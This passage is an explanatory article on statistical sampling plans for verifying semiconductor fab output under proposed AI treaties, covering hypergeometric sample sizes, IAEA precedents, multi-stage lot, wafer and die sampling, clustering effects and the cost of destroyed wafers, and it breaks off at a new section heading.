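# Statistical sampling plans for selecting lots, wafers and dies in chip fab verification

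## What inspectors would be checking in a chip fab

Statistical sampling is a way to judge a large collection of things by examining a few at random. Manufacturers use it to check deliveries of parts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses it to check stocks of uranium and plutonium. In recent years, AI governance researchers have proposed inspecting the semiconductor fabrication plants, or fabs, that make computer chips. Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of AI accelerators, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning, and only a few fabs can make them. Governments that agreed to limit AI development could start by limiting or tracking those chips, and each would then want evidence that a fab in a rival country had made what its operator declared.

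A large fab makes far too many chips for inspectors to open them all, and the most thorough examinations destroy the chip, so inspectors would have to work from a sample. A sampling plan sets how many items they examine, how they pick them, and what they may conclude if every item matches its label. No treaty requires such inspections of fabs today and no fab appears to work under them, so the theory has to come from probability, nuclear inspection and industrial quality control.

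### From blank wafer to tested chip

A leading-edge fab starts with blank wafers, which are polished silicon discs 300 millimetres across. They travel in sealed boxes that normally hold 25. The wafers in one box form a lot, which usually stays together throughout production.

Lithography puts the design onto the wafer. A machine projects the pattern on a mask (a plate that holds one layer of the design) onto a light-sensitive coating, shifts the wafer, and repeats the exposure until copies cover the wafer. Each copy will become a die, a single chip. Other machines then etch, deposit and polish material, and the wafer goes back for the next mask. A current design takes dozens of masks and many hundreds of steps, and each lot takes about three months to finish.

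The masks determine which chip a die becomes. A fab that makes phone processors and accelerators on the same process sends both through largely the same machines, and only an entry in the operator's production software links a given box of wafers to a product. An inspector who watches a box pass on its overhead rail cannot tell which product it holds.

Most wafers in a fab are unfinished. As a round-number example, a plant that starts 1,000 wafers a day and takes 90 days to finish each one holds about 90,000 wafers in progress, or 3,600 lots of 25. A lot in its first days is bare or lightly patterned silicon, which is consistent with almost any declaration, so it matters when inspectors sample a lot as well as which lot they choose.

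Some wafers are never finished because they break, a machine drifts out of tolerance and ruins the batch, or engineers remove them to cut up and examine under a microscope. After the last layer, the remaining wafers go through wafer test, where fine probes touch each die's contacts and run electrical checks that the die passes or fails. The share of dies that pass, called the yield, depends on the product and on how mature the process is, and outsiders rarely know it. Large dies fail more often because each one covers more area where a defect can land. An accelerator die can measure around 800 square millimetres, so only about sixty fit on a wafer, compared with several hundred phone processors. The wafers are then sawn and packaged, often in another building or at another company. For an accelerator, packaging includes mounting the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

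### Three kinds of false declaration

An operator can substitute one product for another across a whole lot. For example, the production record shown to inspectors might list a lot as phone processors when the lithography machines used the masks for an accelerator. Every die in the lot would be an accelerator die, so examining one die from any wafer would show that the record is false, provided inspectors select that lot.

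A fab can also hide accelerators among permitted chips, in a lot whose label is accurate for most of its contents. One wafer in a box of 25 may carry a different product from the rest. A single wafer can also carry several designs, since a mask can hold them side by side (chip companies routinely share masks this way for prototypes). An inspector can therefore choose the right lot and still check the wrong wafer or die. A customer may also deceive the fab, which seems to be how dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, ended up in accelerators sold by the Chinese company Huawei.

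An operator could also declare the design truthfully but report working chips as scrap, either by writing off good wafers as broken or by recording working dies as failures at wafer test. Suppose a wafer has 60 accelerator dies, of which 42 work, and the operator reports 36. The missing six look like ordinary yield loss on any one wafer, but over 1,000 wafers they add up to 6,000 accelerators. Examining the circuitry would not reveal false scrap, because the circuitry matches the declaration. Inspectors would need to retest rejected dies or watch their destruction.

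### What the treaty proposals ask for

Several published proposals include fab inspection, usually as one of many verification methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that inspectors confirm that a fab has the capacity it claims, builds in any agreed security features, and does not produce or distribute chips without authorisation. Inspectors would be supported by cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. The survey rates this as highly feasible in under a year, but the rating assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and the survey describes its ratings as quick estimates that mostly deserve low confidence. A later MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett,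 Scher and Abecassis, 2025), rates fab inspection at medium readiness, which on its scale means that real-world use would still take significant effort. It gives examples of what inspectors might verify, such as that the fab stays within a limit on the number of chips and makes only authorised designs.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI, proposes a treaty whose Article VI would require monitoring of each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging, sale and installation. Any plant where monitoring proved infeasible would have to stop making AI chips, and the treaty's governing council could cap total yearly output. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written.

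In the commentary on Article VI, Scher and colleagues concede that a chip's function is hard to discern from its outward characteristics. They also say AI chips are easy to tell apart from smartphone chips made on the same processes, because AI chips have large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. Both can be true, since an exposed die reveals much more than a closed package. But HBM joins the die only at packaging, so an inspector looking at a wafer in the fab would have to go by the size of the die and the layout of its circuits, including the connections where the memory will later attach.

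Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to test "a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips", and Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking at a sample of chips, possibly midway through production. Both proposals aim to confirm that chips carry the agreed design or the agreed hardware safeguards. A small sample is reasonable for this, because if the operator left a safeguard out of the masks, it will be missing from every die those masks produce. A small sample doesn't work for finding mislabelled lots, because there may be only five among thousands of correctly labelled ones. Neither proposal gives a sample size for fab inspections, and nor do Article VI and the fab entry from Barnett and colleagues.

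### What a sampling plan has to specify

A sampling plan has to specify how large a violation it must catch, which inspectors call the goal quantity. The term comes from nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb. For a fab, it would be the smallest number of undeclared chips that the plan is meant to detect. It should be an absolute number because a percentage of output would let a bigger fab hide more chips. Scher and colleagues make the underlying point about existing chips, arguing that the danger comes from how many are unmonitored, whatever share of the world's stock they represent.

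There is no agreed goal quantity for AI chips, and the plausible figures vary widely. The same draft treaty would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators to sit in a monitored facility. As a goal quantity, 16 H100s would be less than half a wafer, at 42 working dies per wafer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, covers only AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a modest cluster that could be combined with others for a prohibited training run. Making that many would take about 120 wafers, or just under five lots.

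Even with five lots to find among 3,600, inspectors who drew ten at random would have less than a 2% chance of picking any of the five. The 16-chip goal would mean finding a single wafer among 90,000, which in practice means checking nearly all of them. The choice of goal quantity therefore affects how much inspection is needed more than any refinement in the statistics does. The goal quantity also needs a time period, since 5,000 chips a month and 5,000 chips a year are different violations, and a conversion rule, since one newer accelerator can do the work of several H100s.

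The detection probability is the chance that the sample reveals a violation the size of the goal quantity, if there is one. It equals 1 − β, where β is the chance of missing the violation. At a detection probability of 90 per cent, one in ten operators who diverted the goal quantity would go undetected in an inspection. The chance of detection rises with the size of the diversion.

After a clean result from a 90 per cent plan, the probability that the operator is honest still depends on how likely cheating was to begin with, which sampling cannot determine. People often mistake the plan's 90 per cent figure for that probability.

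The required detection probability is a political judgement that depends on what other monitoring the fab has. Scher and Thiergart assume opponents who would spend billions of dollars to evade the rules, and they want verification to raise the cost of cheating by several orders of magnitude, but they accept that weaker measures can help when combined. On that view, a modest detection probability might be acceptable alongside cameras and whistleblowers, but not as the only safeguard.

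Neither figure means much unless inspectors can recognise a mislabelled item when they have one in hand. There are two broad types of test.

An attribute test classifies each item as either matching its declaration or not. For example, an inspector might examine a die under a microscope to check whether it is a phone processor, as declared.

A variables measurement records a value on a continuous scale for each item, such as the number of working dies on a wafer. Pooling the readings from many items can reveal a gap between the declared and true averages that is too small to detect from any one item.

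Inspectors would use an attribute test to detect swapped lots and hidden accelerators. The same kind of test works for false scrap if the operator rejects good dies outright and inspectors can retest them. If the operator instead misstates the yield slightly on every wafer, probably only variables measurements will detect it.

The difficulty of an attribute test depends heavily on what has been falsely declared. Once the die is visible, inspectors can tell a phone processor from an 800-square-millimetre accelerator at a glance, but telling an approved accelerator from a slightly altered version is much harder. Baker and colleagues list a way to authenticate a chip's hardware by stripping a random sample of chips layer by layer, scanning them and verifying the circuits, with oversight of manufacturing as an alternative or an addition. One open research problem they name is how to check whether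 a scanned layout matches the design files it supposedly came from. Inspectors who only want to know whether a lot is of the declared product can use a simpler test, such as comparing a die with a trustworthy reference die of that product.

### Wafers that never reach the list

Inspectors draw their sample from a list that the operator supplies. They will miss any lot the operator leaves off, even if they examine every item on the list. Sampling therefore needs a separate check that the list is complete.

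Inspectors could check a fab's declared output against its physical capacity. Wasil and colleagues suggest using the fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to put an upper limit on how many chips it can produce, but this limit is loose. Suppose ten machines can each expose 2,400 wafers a day and every wafer needs twenty exposures. The fab can then finish at most 1,200 wafers a day. If it declares 1,000, the other 200 may reflect idle machines or hidden production. At 42 working dies each, 200 wafers of accelerators would yield 8,400 chips in one day, more than a 5,000-chip goal quantity. To distinguish idle machines from hidden production, inspectors would need a running exposure count from each machine that the operator could not edit. They could also count incoming blank wafers and check that the fab's mask store contains no masks for undeclared products.

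The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a precedent for watching a plant's exits. As Scher and colleagues describe it, the treaty allowed continuous monitoring at the gates of former missile plants, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Chips are much harder to monitor this way because they are small and light. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 130 grams, so the 120 wafers in the example above weigh about 15 kilograms and would fit in the back of a car. Gate inspectors would have to search small parcels at a plant with heavy daily traffic.

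To turn stolen wafers into usable accelerators, though, someone still has to test the dies, package them and attach HBM, a market that two or three companies dominate. Article VI would put those later stages under monitoring too, so a diverter would have to evade detection both at the fab and after it. A second fab that inspectors don't know about is a harder problem, and concealed manufacturing capability is the evasion method that Wasil and colleagues name for fab inspections. To detect such a fab, Scher and Thiergart rely on satellites, informants and other national intelligence, and they think a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult to build.

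Inspectors in a declared fab can also pick lots from the floor and check them against the declared list. Warehouse auditors work in both directions, picking some entries from the books and looking for the goods, then picking some goods from the shelves and looking for the entries. In a fab, inspectors would stop boxes at random on the floor and ask where they appear on the declared list. This gives them some chance of catching an unlisted lot for as long as it stays in a room they can enter.

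## How many items must be drawn to find one that is mislabelled

Suppose the declared list is complete, but some of the lots are mislabelled. Inspectors draw a random sample of lots and examine each one. They miss the violation only if every lot they draw is correctly labelled, so the sample must be large enough to make that unlikely.

If two of the ten lots on a list are mislabelled and inspectors draw three, the first draw misses both mislabelled lots with probability 8/10. Seven of the remaining nine lots are then correctly labelled, so the second draw misses with probability 7/9, and the third with 6/8. Multiplying these gives a 47% chance of missing both lots and a 53% chance of finding at least one. The fractions shrink because inspectors don't put lots back, so each correctly labelled lot they draw raises the share of mislabelled lots among the rest. For the same reason, a short list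 needs a smaller sample than a long one with the same share of mislabelled items, as *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) explains for batches of measuring instruments.

Statisticians call this pattern of probabilities the hypergeometric distribution. Write N for the number of items on the list, n for the number that inspectors draw, r for the number that are mislabelled, and β for the chance of drawing none of the r. Then

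β = (N − r)! (N − n)! / [N! (N − r − n)!]

where 5!, for example, means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, uses this expression to decide how many items to re-measure when it takes stock of its nuclear material. Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, notes that nobody can rearrange it to give n directly, so a computer has to search for the smallest n that works.

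There is a simpler version, which comes from following the mislabelled items instead of the draws. Each item on the list has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample and a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out. The inspectors fail only if all r mislabelled items stay out. Treating those as independent events gives β ≈ (1 − n/N)^r, and rearranging gives

n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

rounded up to a whole number. In the ten-lot example the simple version puts the chance of a miss at 0.7², or 0.49, against the true 0.47. It always errs in that direction, because each bad lot that stays out of the sample leaves one fewer place outside it for the next. Inspectors who use the simple formula therefore draw slightly more than they need. The excess is tiny: *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* puts it at three items or fewer in every case relevant to nuclear safeguards. The expression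 in brackets was already in use elsewhere, and *A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling*, a report from the Sandia Corporation, includes long tables of it.

### The IAEA's example

The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) gives the example of a plant that makes low-enriched uranium fuel and holds 12,000 items of feed material, each containing 20 kilograms of uranium. The inspectors want to know whether 1,500 kilograms have gone missing. An operator who wants to falsify as few items as possible will take all the uranium from each one, so the smallest number of falsified items is 1,500/20, or 75. For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05, and the sample size is 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)) = 469.87. The inspectors therefore draw 470 items, just under 4% of the list.

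On average, a sample of 470 from that list contains about three of the 75 falsified items. As a rule of thumb, when the number of mislabelled items is large, 95% detection requires a sample big enough to contain three of them on average, because a random sample of that size misses them all about one time in twenty.

The manual also gives a closer approximation, n = ½(1 − β^(1/r))(2N − r + 1), which lowers the result from 470 to 469. The refinement matters only for short lists with many falsified items.

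The manual's second example is a list of 360 plutonium items holding 0.375 kilograms each. The goal quantity is 8 kilograms, or the contents of 21.3 items, and the formula gives a sample of 48, or 13% of the list. The IAEA's more recent safeguards glossary has the same formula but rounds the number of falsified items up to a whole number, here 22, which reduces the sample to 46. The plutonium list is 33 times shorter than the uranium list, but its sample is only about ten times smaller because there are fewer falsified items to find.

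A higher probability of detection requires a larger sample. The glossary gives 20%, 50% and 90% as common levels, which for the uranium list would take 36, 111 and 363 items. A 99% probability would take 715. Certainty would take 11,926 of the 12,000 items, one more than the number of good items on the list.

### Why a single mislabelled item counts

All of these figures assume a zero-acceptance plan, in which one confirmed mislabelled item counts as detection. The IAEA says it uses this rule because no other rule needs a smaller sample. If 1% of a very long list is mislabelled, inspectors need 299 draws for a 95% chance of detection under this rule, but 473 if they act only after finding two mislabelled items.

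A factory that buys parts expects a few bad ones and may well tolerate them. Treaty inspectors who find accelerator dies in a lot labelled as phone processors have less reason to tolerate the discrepancy, since no such lot should exist. The explanation could still be innocent, such as a clerical error or a faulty test (false alarms become a problem in themselves as samples grow). For that reason the IAEA's manual defines detection separately from the response to it. Inspectors might check every item in the group, or let the plant correct its records before another inspection, but according to the manual they would most likely estimate how much the discrepancy affects the plant's overall material accounts.

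Border inspectors who check plants and timber for pests use the same arithmetic. The International Plant Protection Convention's standard *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016) warns that accepting no bad items in the sample does not guarantee that the shipment has none. Inspectors can claim only that infestation is below the level they planned to detect, at the stated confidence. The standard also forbids repeating a properly conducted draw in the hope of a different result. A fab agreement would need the same rule for both sides, because an operator who could demand a fresh sample after a failed one would defeat a zero-acceptance plan.

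### A share of the list or a fixed number

When the list is very long, removing one item hardly changes what is left. The chance of a clean sample is then (1 − share)^n, where the share is the fraction of items mislabelled, and the sample size is n = ln β / ln(1 − share). EPPO's *Sampling of consignments for visual phytosanitary inspection* (2006), the European counterpart of the plant-inspection standard, gives this formula for large shipments. The table compares it with the exact sample sizes for shorter lists, all for 95% detection.

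| Share mislabelled | List of 1,000 | List of 10,000 | Very long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 5% | 57 | 59 | 59 |
| 1% | 258 | 294 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 2,588 | 2,995 |

For a fixed mislabelled share, the length of the list barely affects the required sample size unless the share is only a few items. In the bottom left cell, 0.1% of 1,000 is a single item, and finding it means checking almost the whole list. At the larger shares, Wendelberger checked that the required samples (29 items for 10%, 59 for 5% and 99 for 3%) stay the same for lists of 15,000 to 10 million items.

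The goal quantity for AI chips is an absolute number, so the percentage of mislabelled lots that an inspection must detect is smaller at a larger plant. Sampling 59 lots would be enough at a plant of any size if 5% were the level that mattered, but 5% of a larger plant's lots contains more chips. The IPPC standard describes the same problem with infested shipments and suggests setting the tolerance as a number of items per shipment when the number matters.

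When the number of mislabelled items is fixed, dividing both sides of the formula by N gives n/N = 1 − β^(1/r). The right-hand side does not depend on N, the length of the list, so the sampling fraction stays constant as the list grows. The next table shows the fraction for 95% detection and what it means for the example fab with 3,600 lots in progress.

| Mislabelled lots | Sampling fraction | Sample from 3,600 lots |
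|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 107 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 501 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 932 |
| 5 | 45.1% | 1,623 |
| 2 | 77.6% | 2,796 |
| 1 | 95.0% | 3,420 |

If the fab were twice as big, the last column would double. Catching the five-lot diversion of 5,000 accelerators in a single inspection would require examining nearly half the lots in the fab. Even a 50% chance of detecting it would require examining about 13% of them, or 467 lots.

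The two tables also show when sampling a flat percentage works. EPPO reproduces a comparison for trucks on which one box in ten is infested. Opening 2% of the boxes gives a 19% chance of detecting the infestation on a truck with 100 boxes and a 99.8% chance on one with 3,000. Opening 22 to 29 boxes gives a chance of about 95% on any truck with 50 or more. Both plant standards therefore warn against a flat percentage, and that warning is right when the target is a fixed proportion of items. If the target is a fixed number of items, a flat percentage keeps the detection probability the same from one list to the next. Detecting a small number of mislabelled lots, however, takes a percentage far above 2%.

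### When the test misses

The calculation so far assumes that an inspector who draws a mislabelled item always recognises it. The IAEA's glossary defines the selection probability as the chance of drawing a bad item and the identification probability as the chance of recognising it. Detection requires both steps, so a plan designed for a 90% chance of detection will achieve less if the test is imperfect.

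On a very long list, a test that misses some mislabelled items lowers the share that inspectors can find. If 1% of items are mislabelled and the test misses 20% of them, inspectors can find only 0.8% of the list to be mislabelled. Putting 0.8% into the formula raises the sample from 299 to 373. The IPPC standard adjusts for imperfect tests in the same way and also uses an 80% success rate as its example. It includes infections without symptoms and human error among the causes of misses.

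When the number of mislabelled items is fixed, the sampling fraction has to rise by the same factor, 1/0.8. For five lots among 3,600, the sample goes from 1,623 to 2,029. Inspectors can't draw more than the whole list, however. With one mislabelled lot and a test that misses one time in five, examining all 3,600 lots once gives an 80% chance of detection. Reaching 95% requires a better test or a second, independent one.

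All of this assumes that misses are independent. That is reasonable for a tired inspector who misreads one slide in five, but not for an operator who has found a way to make one product pass for another, because a disguise that defeats the test on one lot will probably defeat it on the next. If there is a 20% chance that such a disguise works every time, no sample size can raise the detection probability above 80%. Drawing more items compensates for random mistakes but not for a test that measures the wrong thing, so it is important to know why a test misses as well as how often.

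### Conditions the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the list is complete, that the draw is random and that the test is valid, but it does not show that these conditions hold in any particular fab. It would still give 1,623 lots if the operator had left a production line off the list.

Incomplete records are a problem in nuclear inspection too. An operator could ship material to a secret plant without recording it, and according to the IAEA's manual, complete protection against this would need other checks, such as comparing what one site shipped with what the next received.

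A random draw means that every possible set of n items is equally likely. It then doesn't matter where the operator puts the mislabelled lots, because five boxes side by side in one corner are as likely to be drawn as five scattered across the building. If the draw isn't random, the percentages are not valid. EPPO tells its inspectors to avoid examining only the accessible part of a shipment, and the IPPC standard warns that choices that feel random to an inspector may have a bias the inspector doesn't notice. In a fab, the equivalent of the accessible part is whichever boxes the overhead transport system can deliver quickly to the inspection room, and the operator controls that system.

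The validity of the test is harder to judge. Nuclear inspectors can get useful evidence from crude checks, such as the manual's example of tipping a container to see whether its weight roughly matches the records. A wafer of phone processors weighs about the same as a wafer of accelerators, so inspectors would have to look at the circuits. Nobody appears to have measured how often an inspector in a fab would mistake one declared product for another.

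## Drawing lots, then wafers, then dies

So far, we have treated each lot as a single item. In practice, inspectors draw a lot, then a wafer from that lot, then a die from that wafer. They can therefore draw a lot that contains what they are looking for and still miss it by choosing the wrong wafer or die.

Drawing lots, then wafers from those lots, then dies from those wafers is called multi-stage sampling. *Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research* distinguishes a one-stage design, in which surveyors pick groups, called clusters, at random and examine everything in them, from a two-stage design, in which they also sample at random within each chosen cluster. In a fab, lots are clusters of wafers and wafers are clusters of dies, so there are three stages.

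### The chance of detection at each stage

Suppose that a share a of the lots contains something mislabelled. Within those lots a share b of the wafers is affected, and on those wafers a share c of the dies. Inspectors draw n lots, m wafers from each lot and d dies from each wafer. It is easiest to start from the dies and work outwards:

C = 1 − (1 − c)^d

B = 1 − (1 − bC)^m

1 − β = 1 − (1 − aB)^n

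C is the chance that the dies drawn from an affected wafer include a mislabelled one. A wafer drawn from an affected lot exposes the violation with probability b × C, because the wafer must be affected and the dies drawn from it must include a mislabelled one. B is the chance that at least one of the m wafers exposes the violation, and the last line does the same calculation for lots.

For example, suppose 5% of lots are affected, five of the 25 wafers in each affected lot have been swapped, and half the dies on those wafers are mislabelled. Inspectors take two wafers per lot and three dies per wafer. Then C is 87.5%, b × C is 17.5%, and B is 32%. Inspectors will find a mislabelled die in only 1.6% of the lots they open, so they need to open 187 lots for a 95% chance of detection. If every die in the affected lots were mislabelled, 59 lots would be enough.

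The three lines treat draws as independent, which is close enough for a long list of lots but wrong for a box of 25 wafers. If one wafer is swapped and inspectors examine all 25, their chance of finding the swapped wafer among those they examine is 100%, but the formula for B gives 64%. Within a lot, inspectors should use the exact hypergeometric formula.

Veterinary surveys use plans of this kind, with herds as the clusters. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* (Casey-Bryars, Tratalos and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan that samples nine animals from each of 62 herds. It was designed to have a 95% chance of detecting a cattle disease that had reached 5% of herds and 30% of the animals in each infected herd. A sample of nine animals misses an infected herd about 4% of the time, so the plan needs slightly more than the 59 herds that would be enough if no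 infected herd were missed.

Casey-Bryars and colleagues could have reached the same 95% with around 200 blood tests instead of 558 by testing one animal from each of about 200 herds. But that would have tripled the farm visits, which they set out to minimise. In a fab, reaching more boxes is probably easier than examining more wafers, because an overhead track can bring any box to the inspection room, while a close examination of a wafer is slow and may destroy it.

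### Why a second wafer from the same lot adds little

A lithography machine normally processes all 25 wafers in a lot with the same masks and settings. If the first wafer an inspector takes from a lot carries phone processors, the other 24 very probably do too.

The correlation within clusters, written ρ, measures this likeness. For an attribute test, ρ = (q − p)/(1 − p), where p is the share of all wafers that are mislabelled and q is the chance that a wafer is mislabelled given that another from the same lot is. If every lot is either entirely mislabelled or entirely correct, q and ρ are both 1. If the mislabelled wafers are scattered at random across the fab, finding one doesn't change the chance that another wafer from its lot is mislabelled, so q equals p and ρ is 0.

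Survey statisticians turn ρ into a penalty called the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of wafers drawn by D gives the number of independently chosen wafers that would be about as informative. If ρ = 1 and all 25 wafers are drawn from each lot, D is 25, so 300 wafers are as informative as 12 chosen independently.

If 1% of a fab's lots are wholly mislabelled, sampling one wafer from each of 299 lots detects the problem with probability 1 − 0.99^299, or 95%. Sampling all 25 wafers from each of 12 lots takes about the same number of wafers, but the probability is only 1 − 0.99^12, or 11%, because wafers from the same lot all give the same result.

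The next table extends the comparison to lots that are only partly mislabelled. In every case, 1% of lots are affected and inspectors examine about 300 wafers.

| Mislabelled wafers in each affected lot | 299 lots, 1 wafer each | 60 lots, 5 wafers each | 12 lots, all 25 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 95% | 45% | 11% |
| 5 | 45% | 35% | 11% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |

For a fixed number of sampled wafers, spreading them over as many lots as possible is the best plan or nearly as good as the best. The advantage shrinks as the number of mislabelled wafers per affected lot falls, and it disappears when each affected lot has just one.

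The design effect is only a guide here, because statisticians derived it for estimating averages. In the middle cell of the table, it gives a 30% chance of detection, while counting the possible draws gives 35%.

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for mislabelled lots in a fab, so a value near 1 is an inference from how fabs process lots. Studies in other fields use lower values. *Seroprevalence and Risk Factors of Contagious Bovine Pleuropneumonia* cites an earlier finding that ρ rarely exceeds 0.20 for infectious diseases in livestock, but even a ρ of 0.20 gives a design effect of 5.6 with 24 animals per herd. *Seroprevalence of border disease virus and other pestiviruses in sheep in Algeria* assumed a ρ of only 0.05 with ten sheep per flock and still had to raise its sample from 382 animals to 554.

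The closest chipmaking figure for ρ comes from a small research line in Italy. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 production runs of a light-sensing transistor. About half the variation in the device's gain (how strongly it amplifies) lay between runs, so ρ was near 0.5. With 25 wafers per run, that would give a design effect of about 13. Because all the wafers were the same product, the figure describes ordinary manufacturing drift and is more relevant to variables measurements than to telling one product from another.

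Ignoring clustering can make a sampling plan look stronger than it is. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* describes a deer surveillance scheme that tests 30 animals in each of 100 primary units, aiming for a 95% chance of detection when 0.1% of animals are infected. The scheme achieves this if the infected animals are spread evenly, but the chance falls to about 62% if they are concentrated in 1% of the units, where one animal in ten is infected. According to Casey-Bryars and colleagues, a French programme that considered only the overall share of infected cattle may have missed bluetongue that was present between 2013 and 2015. Officials later revised the programme to allow for clustering, but they also lowered its target, so clustering may not have been the whole problem.

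Clustering lowers the chance of finding an infestation when inspectors draw neighbouring items together, which the IPPC standard on plant inspection describes as often the most practical method. The standard says clustering always lowers that chance, usually by a small amount, but *Sample size for inspection intended to manage risk within mixed consignments* (Lane, Cannon and colleagues, 2019) points out that this does not apply to a truly random draw from the whole consignment. In the example fab, 299 wafers drawn at random from all 90,000 would come from about 287 different lots and would still give a roughly 95% chance of detection.

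### Split lots and mixed wafers

Sampling one wafer per lot is a good plan as long as any mislabelling applies to whole lots. But an operator can also split a lot so that some of its wafers get the masks for a different product. Fabs already split lots to compare two recipes in experiments, so their production software can handle split lots.

If one wafer in the box is swapped, an inspector who draws a single wafer from that box has a 4% chance of picking it. With five swapped wafers the chance is 20%, and it takes 11 wafers from the box to reach 95%. For a single swapped wafer it takes 24. When 1% of lots each hide one wafer, inspectors would have to open 299 lots and examine all 25 wafers in every one, or 7,475 wafers, to have the 95% chance that 299 wafers gave before. Drawing one wafer per lot would take about the same number of wafers, but from some 7,500 lots. Opening whole boxes therefore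 makes sense against thinly split lots, because it saves handling and costs nothing in detection. (Whether an operator would rather pack or spread the mislabelled wafers depends on the plan they expect to face.)

Records can also merge physically distinct lots, even when nobody is cheating. In the Italian data, one batch number covered 45 wafers, although a furnace carrier typically holds 25. Amirabgir and colleagues found that the relation between a wafer's place in the sequence and its gain reversed at wafer 26, where the typical gain also jumped, and they concluded that the batch was two runs. An inspector who took one wafer from the first 25 would have learned nothing about the other 20.

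Wafers that carry several designs need a closer inspection of their dies, and the right method depends on how the operator mixes the designs. If two designs share a mask, every exposure prints both, so the same pair repeats across the wafer. An inspector who picks one die at random could pick the permitted design every time. Examining every die within one exposure solves this because the exposure includes every design on the mask.

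Current lithography machines can print an area of at most about 26 by 33 millimetres at once. An accelerator die of 800 square millimetres nearly fills that area and leaves no room for a phone processor on the same mask. To mix the two, the operator would have to change masks partway through each wafer, so that accelerators filled only certain positions. If they filled six of 60 positions, inspectors would have to draw 23 dies at random for a 95% chance of finding one. But a single low-magnification image of the whole wafer would reveal the accelerators, because dies of such different sizes cannot sit on the same grid. Accelerators assembled from several smaller dies would be easier to mix in.

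Some differences between dies don't show up in an image. Chipmakers commonly set electronic fuses on each die during testing, for instance to switch off a faulty core. If an agreement required a safeguard that depended on those fuses, an operator could leave it off on one die in ten while the circuitry still matched the approved design. To find the altered dies, inspectors would have to test dies electrically. If the altered dies were spread evenly over all production, testing 29 dies would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and it would hardly matter which wafers the tested dies came from.

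False scrap is similar. In the earlier example, the wafer's reject pile holds 24 dies, six of which work. If the operator did this on every wafer, retesting 11 rejected dies drawn at random would give a 95% chance of finding a working one. Inspectors would then have to rule out a marginal or intermittent fault as the reason that die first failed.

### What a removed wafer costs

Inspecting a wafer takes time. Some production steps must follow one another within hours, before an exposed surface degrades, so wafers held too long for inspection can spoil. *A Review of Bayesian Methods in Electronic Design Automation* (2023) notes that probing a wafer electrically is slow and can damage it through mechanical stress, and describes methods that estimate the rest of a wafer from a few measured dies. These methods rely on dies varying smoothly across a wafer, so they may miss a deliberate substitution,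 which need not fit that pattern.

Cutting out a die before the wafer is finished destroys the wafer. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but TrendForce, a market-research firm, cites press estimates of around $20,000 for a finished wafer on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and $25,000 to $27,000 from other sources. TrendForce also reports that Nvidia planned its Rubin accelerators for that process. *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (TrendForce, 2026) says the price is expected to rise by up to 15% in the second half of the year. *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* (Tom's Hardware) repeats rumours of $30,000 per wafer for the next generation and $45,000 for the one after.

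Destroying 299 wafers at $20,000 to $27,000 each would cost $6 million to $8 million per inspection and use up about 30% of a day's output in the example fab. Destroying one wafer from each of the 1,623 lots needed to catch five mislabelled lots among 3,600 would cost $32 million to $44 million. These figures are the price of replacing the wafers, but if the fab is fully booked and can't replace them, the customer loses the chips. The 42 working dies on a wafer would sell for about $1 million at an assumed $25,000 per finished accelerator, although that price also covers memory and packaging.

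A wafer pulled early costs less to lose because it has undergone less processing. Die size and spacing are visible after the first patterned layers, so an inspector looking for large accelerator dies among phone processors could sample then. To confirm the details of a circuit, the inspector would have to wait for later layers.

Equipment for pulling wafers partway through production already exists. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes an automated overhead track that carries wafers between two adjacent fabs owned by SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, and argues that it helps the company get around American export controls. Such a track can also carry a lot out of an inspected building halfway through production, so inspectors would need to draw from a list that covers both buildings.

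Taking a die wastes the least product after the fab has sawn the finished wafer, because only that one chip is lost. By then the die has left its lot, and inspectors depend on records to trace it back. Amirabgir and colleagues score such records by checking whether each wafer traces to exactly one batch recipe, whether it has die measurements, and whether its die count is plausible. Inspectors could run the same checks before drawing anything, since they can't determine a wafer's chance of selection if it belongs to no lot on the list, or to two.

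## Dividing output by product, process and tools

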